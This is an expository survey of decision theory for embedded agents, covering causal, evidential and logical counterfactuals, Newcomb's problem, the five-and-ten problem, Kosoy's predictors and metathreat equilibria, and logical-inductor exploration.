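Suppose two agents run the same deterministic program on the same input, and each must cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both defect, each gets 1/3. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.

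Let $q$ be the probability that the other program cooperates. The causal counterfactuals are

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \mathrm{do}(C)] = \tfrac{2}{3}q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u \mid \mathrm{do}(D)] = \tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Defecting is better by 1/3 for every $q$. So if each estimate is within 1/6 of the truth, maximisers with joint predictors both defect. The correct value of $q$ is then 0, and both agents get 1/3. Their predictions are accurate, so better predictors would not help them.

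The other two counterfactuals favour cooperation:

| Counterfactual | Value of C | Value of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 1/3 | D |
| Evidential | 2/3 | 1/3 | C |
| Logical | 2/3 | 1/3 | C |

The evidential value of C is 2/3 because an agent that cooperates learns that its copy does too. The agent must have some uncertainty about its choice, since conditioning on C when it is already certain to defect would mean dividing by zero. The logical value is also 2/3, because both agents compute the same function, which cannot return C for one and D for the other.

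If the programs are only similar and match with probability $r$, the evidential values are $2r/3$ for C and $1 - 2r/3$ for D, so cooperation is better when $r$ is above 3/4. No comparable formula exists for the logical counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's "logical control" over a similar program should drop sharply as the programs become less similar, but leave open how this would work.

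### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The evidential and logical values differ when a correlation comes from something other than a copy or a prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends choosing by logical counterfactuals and compares two problems to show the difference.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains \$1,000 and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time has already put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box.

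In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth \$1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth \$1,000,000. To make the comparison exact, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

The evidential values are then the same in both problems. Leaving the \$1,000 is worth \$990,000, and taking it is worth \$11,000. An agent that uses these values takes one box and does not smoke. Taking the \$1,000 has the higher causal value in both problems, because it changes neither the box's contents nor the chance of cancer.

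An agent that uses logical counterfactuals takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so if the procedure's output were different, the prediction would be different too. The lesion contains no such model, and the agent's chance of having it stays the same whichever output the agent considers.

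### The causal theorist's defence

Joint causal predictors are accurate in Newcomb's problem too. We can treat the person who fills the opaque box as another player who wants to predict correctly. She expects the agent to take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque one empty. The agent's predictor predicts a payoff of \$0 for taking only the opaque box and \$1,000 for taking both. An agent that takes only the opaque box anyway gives up \$1,000.

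Causal theorists such as Joyce accept that agents who take one box tend to end up richer, but argue that the problem rewards irrationality. A predictor could just as well pay people to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards the decision, however the agent reaches it. They add that, before the prediction, a causal agent would make a binding commitment to take only the opaque box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it, but would refuse to commit to not smoking. So Newcomb's problem differs from the lesion problem even by the standards of causal decision theory.

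The commitment argument doesn't settle what to do once the boxes are in place, because by then the agent's choice can't affect the prediction. A causal theorist can recommend committing before the prediction, which does affect it, and still recommend taking both boxes to anyone who didn't commit. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment could affect the prediction.

The agent's self-knowledge may also matter. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) analyses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has all of the agent's data and possibly more. If the agent does not believe the predictor knows more about the agent's decision system than the agent does, taking both boxes is the only optimal choice under the paper's definition of a counterfactual.

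### Agents that may be inside a simulation

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) looks for causal reasons to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, and the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If the agent is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to add \$1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs \$1,000. With equal credence in each, taking one box is better by \$499,500 in expectation, and it remains better as long as the agent's credence in being simulated is above 1/1001.

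The same reasoning can produce cooperation between the two programs. Suppose the other program chooses by simulating the agent and copying the result. If the agent is the simulation, cooperating raises its payoff by 2/3, and if it is real, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1/3. If the agent gives these two cases equal credence, cooperating raises its expected payoff by 1/6.

The agent has to assign credences carefully when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose the predictor flips a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box with probability 1/2, and on tails she simulates the agent and acts on the result. Overall, her prediction is right 75% of the time. The agent might be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. The thirding rule assigns 1/3 to each possibility. The rival halfing rule assigns 1/2 to the first and 1/4 to each of the others.

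Both rules favour one box when the prize is \$1,000,000. If the prize is only \$2,500, one box still earns more on average, \$1,875 compared with \$1,625. But the rules now disagree about the causal advantage of taking one box:

$$\text{Thirding: } \tfrac{1}{3}(2500) - \tfrac{2}{3}(1000) \approx 167, \qquad \text{Halfing: } \tfrac{1}{4}(2500) - \tfrac{3}{4}(1000) = -125$$

Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if an agent's environment depends on the agent only through exact copies, a policy that is best on average passes the causal test under a general form of thirding. A policy passes if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate.

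Cooper and colleagues extend this result to other kinds of dependence. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides on two separate awakenings and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, mutual defection 2, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation 0. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

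$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

This is how Theodora would behave if she simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies pass the causal test:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average utility |
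|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, but the second is the worst possible. The theorem guarantees that the best policy passes the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose that policy.

The method also requires the others' behaviour to depend continuously on the agent's probabilities. A predictor who fills the box only for agents certain to take one box would violate this. For some discontinuous cases, Cooper and colleagues find that no reasonable assignment of credences always makes the best policy pass. Their approach also remains causal, because an agent that may be simulated affects either the prediction or its own physical choice, but never both, whereas a logical counterfactual changes both.

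### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof about its own output can choose wrongly even when no copy or predictor is involved. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent $A$ that knows its own program and the program of the world $U$. The world pays whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if $A = 5$ then $U = x$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = y$". If it finds one with $x > y$, it takes \$5. Otherwise, it takes \$10.

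An agent that searches for long enough takes \$5. Let $\sigma$ be the sentence "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$".

1. Suppose $\sigma$ has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and takes \$5.
2. The first half of $\sigma$ is then true, because the world pays \$5.
3. The second half is also true, because $A = 10$ is false, and in logic a conditional whose first part is false is true whatever follows.
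4. A proof of $\sigma$ would therefore make $\sigma$ true, and the agent's proof system can verify this.
5. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of $\sigma$ would make $\sigma$ true, it can prove $\sigma$.

The agent finds this proof and takes \$5. The sentence "if I take \$10, I get nothing" is then true in the logical sense because the agent never takes \$10. Further reasoning doesn't expose a mistake, since every step is valid.

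An agent could instead search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds about both actions. It would take \$10 here, because a short proof shows what each action really pays. But if we replaced the world program with an equivalent one that was harder to analyse, the proof of the real payoffs would get longer, while the spurious proof would hardly change.

Uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can go through the same proof within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then has a positive probability, but the agent expects a bad outcome because it would be malfunctioning. If it always goes left for this reason, its estimate for going right is not a useful guide.

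### What a test of every action assumes

A predictor of causal counterfactuals avoids the spurious value. Its target for taking \$10 is the result of running the world with 10 in the agent's slot, which is \$10 even if the agent's program returns 5. A predictor that assigned \$0 to taking \$10 would therefore fail Kosoy's test, which covers every action, including those the agent doesn't take.

This solution requires someone to have already marked the agent's slot in the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that separating the agent from the rest of the world in this way is most of the work of solving the problem. Their embedded agent, Emmy, sees no such slot from the inside.

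The counterfactual may also be logically impossible. If a deterministic program returns D on some input, supposing that it returns C on that input contradicts a mathematical fact. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that agents embedded in their environment need a theory of such impossible suppositions, called counterpossibles, and discusses one approach based on causal graphs and another on proof search.

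*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* criticizes logical counterfactuals with the example of a robot that takes action X and later simulates its own source code, which also returns X. To suppose that the robot had taken Y, we must suppose either that the same code returned something else or that the robot was running different code. The causal counterfactual between two copies is no less strange, because it requires one copy to cooperate while the other runs the same program on the same input and defects.

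Testing cannot determine which supposition is right, because the result depends on which programs' outputs we replace. Suppose we replace only one program's output with a random action while the other program defects as usual. Cooperation then yields 0 and defection 1/3, which are the causal values. If we instead replace both outputs with the same random action, cooperation yields 2/3 and defection 1/3, which are the logical values. A predictor can match either set of results perfectly, so before training it we must decide whether a change in the agent's output should also change its copy's output.

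*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two research directions as promising, logical counterfactuals and policy selection. In policy selection, the agent chooses a whole plan of responses instead of a single act.

### Estimating logical values by regression

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which Demski and Garrabrant also discuss, evaluates an action by the expected utility given that the agent's algorithm returns that action. An optimal predictor can estimate this quantity if the algorithm is deterministic and its output is hard to predict. For an action C, we treat "the algorithm returns C" as a condition on the question and estimate the utility when that condition holds. *Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* gives a sufficient condition for these estimates to be stable even on questions where the algorithm returns a different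 action.

But joint predictors generally need random advice, so the agents that use them are random too. In January 2016, Kosoy proposed a definition for random algorithms based on linear regression. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the program returns action $a$. This probability is itself uncertain to a reasoner who has not worked out what the program does. The values of the actions are the numbers $v_a$ that minimise

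$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(u - \sum_a p_a v_a\Big)^2\right]$$

Suppose the two programs cooperate with the same probability $p$ but flip separate coins. Their average payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}p = \tfrac{2}{3}p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)$$

If the reasoner thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, the average payoff is either 5/12 or 7/12. The regression fits both exactly with values of 2/3 for C and 1/3 for D, which are the logical values.

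A simpler method weights each possible payoff by the probability of the action, giving $\mathbb{E}[u\,p_a]/\mathbb{E}[p_a]$. The result is 13/24 for C and 11/24 for D, which greatly understates the difference. Kosoy rejects this formula because it would lead to behaviour like evidential decision theory's. The formula assigns values to the actions even when there is only one possible world and so nothing to compare.

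Regression gives no unique answer in that case. If the reasoner is certain that $p = 1/2$, the payoff is 1/2, and any two values that average 1/2 fit perfectly. The agent must therefore remain uncertain about its own probabilities.

Kosoy defines relative optimal predictors, which must do nearly as well at this regression as any other efficient predictor. We can construct one by predicting the products $p_a p_b$ and $u\,p_a$ and then solving the resulting linear equations. Kosoy proves that the solutions nearly agree on average if the matrix of predicted products is far enough from singular. The bound on their disagreement grows like $\gamma^5$, where $\gamma$ is the reciprocal of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. In the example, $\gamma$ is 8 and $\gamma^5$ is 32,768. If the two possible values of $p$ were 0.49 and 0.51, $\gamma$ would be 5,000 and $\gamma^5$ about $3 \times 10^{18}$, so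 the predictors would have to be extremely accurate.

Kosoy also shows that regression recovers the expected values when utility is linear in the program's probabilities and an efficient program can compute the coefficients. Regression can mislead when utility is not linear. Suppose two copies of a program each get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The average payoff is $2p(1-p)$, which is 3/8 whether $p$ is 1/4 or 3/4, so regression assigns 3/8 to both actions. But if the program were certain to return either action, both copies would get 0. The theorems do not establish how agents that act on these estimates would play.

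### Metathreat equilibria

Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is that players who reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion, and so should choose the option that is best for all of them. This works for two copies of one program, but not for an asymmetric game where the players have different actions. *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) proposed an equilibrium for any finite game, based on players who respond to each other's strategies.

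A causal agent has a reason to rewrite itself if others will read the new code before acting. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's. A program that cooperates only with programs containing its own code can sustain mutual cooperation, since switching to another program would provoke defection. But programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as are pairs that recognise each other and cooperate with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, so Kosoy restricts the programs.

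At level 0, the players simply play the original game. At level 1, each player chooses a response, which is a rule that takes the other players' actions and $m$ coin flips and returns an action. In a prisoner's dilemma, two numbers describe a response: the probability $c$ of cooperating if the other cooperates and the probability $d$ of cooperating if the other defects. If the players cooperate with probabilities $x$ and $y$, these must satisfy

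$$x = c_1 y + d_1(1-y), \qquad y = c_2 x + d_2(1-x)$$

Each response must also have at least one action that remains possible whatever the others do. This rules out exact copying, which would let two players who copied each other cooperate with any probability. With the restriction, the equations have exactly one solution. At level 2, the players choose responses to level-1 responses, and so on.

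A level-$k$ metathreat equilibrium is an outcome that the players approach at that level as $m$ grows. For each $m$, Kosoy takes a limit of equilibria between softmax agents as their temperatures fall to zero. This limit excludes strategies that do well only because nobody makes a mistake.

The expected solution at level 1 is a forgiving form of tit for tat, with $c = 1$ and $d = 2^{-m}$. If both players use it, the only consistent probability of cooperation is 1. With the payoffs above and $m = 10$, a player gets about 0.334 by always defecting against this response and 0.667 by cooperating.

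Two players who always defect are still in Nash equilibrium at level 1, because neither can do better against the other. But a player who never cooperates with a defector and nearly always returns cooperation ($d = 0$ and $c = 1 - 2^{-m}$) does equally well against constant defection and better against opponents who respond strongly to cooperation. At a positive temperature, such opponents occur with some probability, which breaks the tie in favour of more cooperative responses.

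Kosoy proves that metathreat equilibria exist for every game and level, but only conjectures that mutual cooperation is the unique level-1 outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. The argument also depends on the payoffs, because both players would want to cooperate less often if mutual cooperation were worth less than the average of lone defection and lone cooperation (1/2 here). Kosoy leaves open whether the equilibria stop changing at high levels and whether they are always Pareto efficient.

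Fourny (2017) extends superrationality in another way, for games with pure strategies and no ties. His equilibrium does not always exist, but when it does, it is unique and Pareto optimal. The method repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player less than that player could guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1/3, so the method first removes the two outcomes with a lone defector, in which the other player gets 0. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2/3, so the method then removes mutual defection.

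Kosoy links metathreats to predictors through a two-stage plan. In the first stage, the agent uses an optimal predictor to estimate the logical value of adopting each response, then chooses one at random, with higher-valued responses more likely to be chosen. In the second stage, it predicts the opponent's action and applies the chosen response. The predictor now has enough resources to determine with certainty what the opponent chose in the first stage.

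In a comment on abramdemski's 2015 post *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Kosoy described a metathreat as a policy that assigns an action to each possible "logical universe", where the uncertainty is about the other players' lower-level metathreats. This approach is not yet a general decision theory because it has to identify an opponent and the opponent's actions explicitly. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* proves theorems only for causal counterfactuals, and these lead to mutual defection. In the discussion of that post, Kosoy said the next step was to adapt its results to logical counterfactuals so that the agents would reach metathreat equilibria.

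### Traders that predict the result of each action

A logical inductor, also called a Garrabrant inductor, assigns probabilities to logical statements by running a market. Traders are programs that bet on the statements, and the inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, adapts the market so that it gives a separate forecast for every action. On day $n$, the agent does the following:

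1. It gives each trader a possible action $a$ and asks for a trading strategy on the assumption that the agent takes $a$.
2. It combines these strategies into a set of probabilities $P_n[a]$, and repeats both steps for every other action.
3. It computes expected utility from each set of probabilities and takes the action with the highest.
4. It records the forecast for the action taken, which determines how much influence each trader has on later days.

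The forecasts $P_n[a_n]$ for the actions the agent takes form a logical inductor over efficient traders that know those actions. The other forecasts have no such guarantee. Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a natural baseline and thinks it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

A repeated five-and-ten problem shows how this could happen. If the traders with the most influence predict that taking the \$5 yields \$5 and taking the \$10 yields nothing, the agent takes the \$5. Their forecast for that action comes true, so they keep their influence. The agent never takes the \$10, so another trader's correct prediction that it would yield \$10 is never tested.

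*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) tries to use the inductor's earlier beliefs, from a time $k < n$ when it was less certain what the agent would do. Its definition is

$$P_n(\phi \mid \psi) := \sum_y P_k(\phi \mid \psi \wedge Y = y)\, P_n(Y = y)$$

Here $\psi$ is the supposed action, $\phi$ is a possible result, and $Y$ is a quantity that was independent of the action according to the earlier beliefs. The agent thus keeps what it has since learned about $Y$ but forgets what it has learned about its own choice. The post's author later added that the proposal has major flaws and does not quite work. The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of $Y$, and the post gives no satisfactory rule for choosing it.

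Another way to correct the untested forecasts is to make the agent take each action occasionally. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. With unpredictable exploration, it would sometimes take the \$10, and the trader with the correct forecast would gain influence.

But exploration measures what happens when an action comes as a surprise. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing. If the applicant had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see it in the code and would not hire the applicant.
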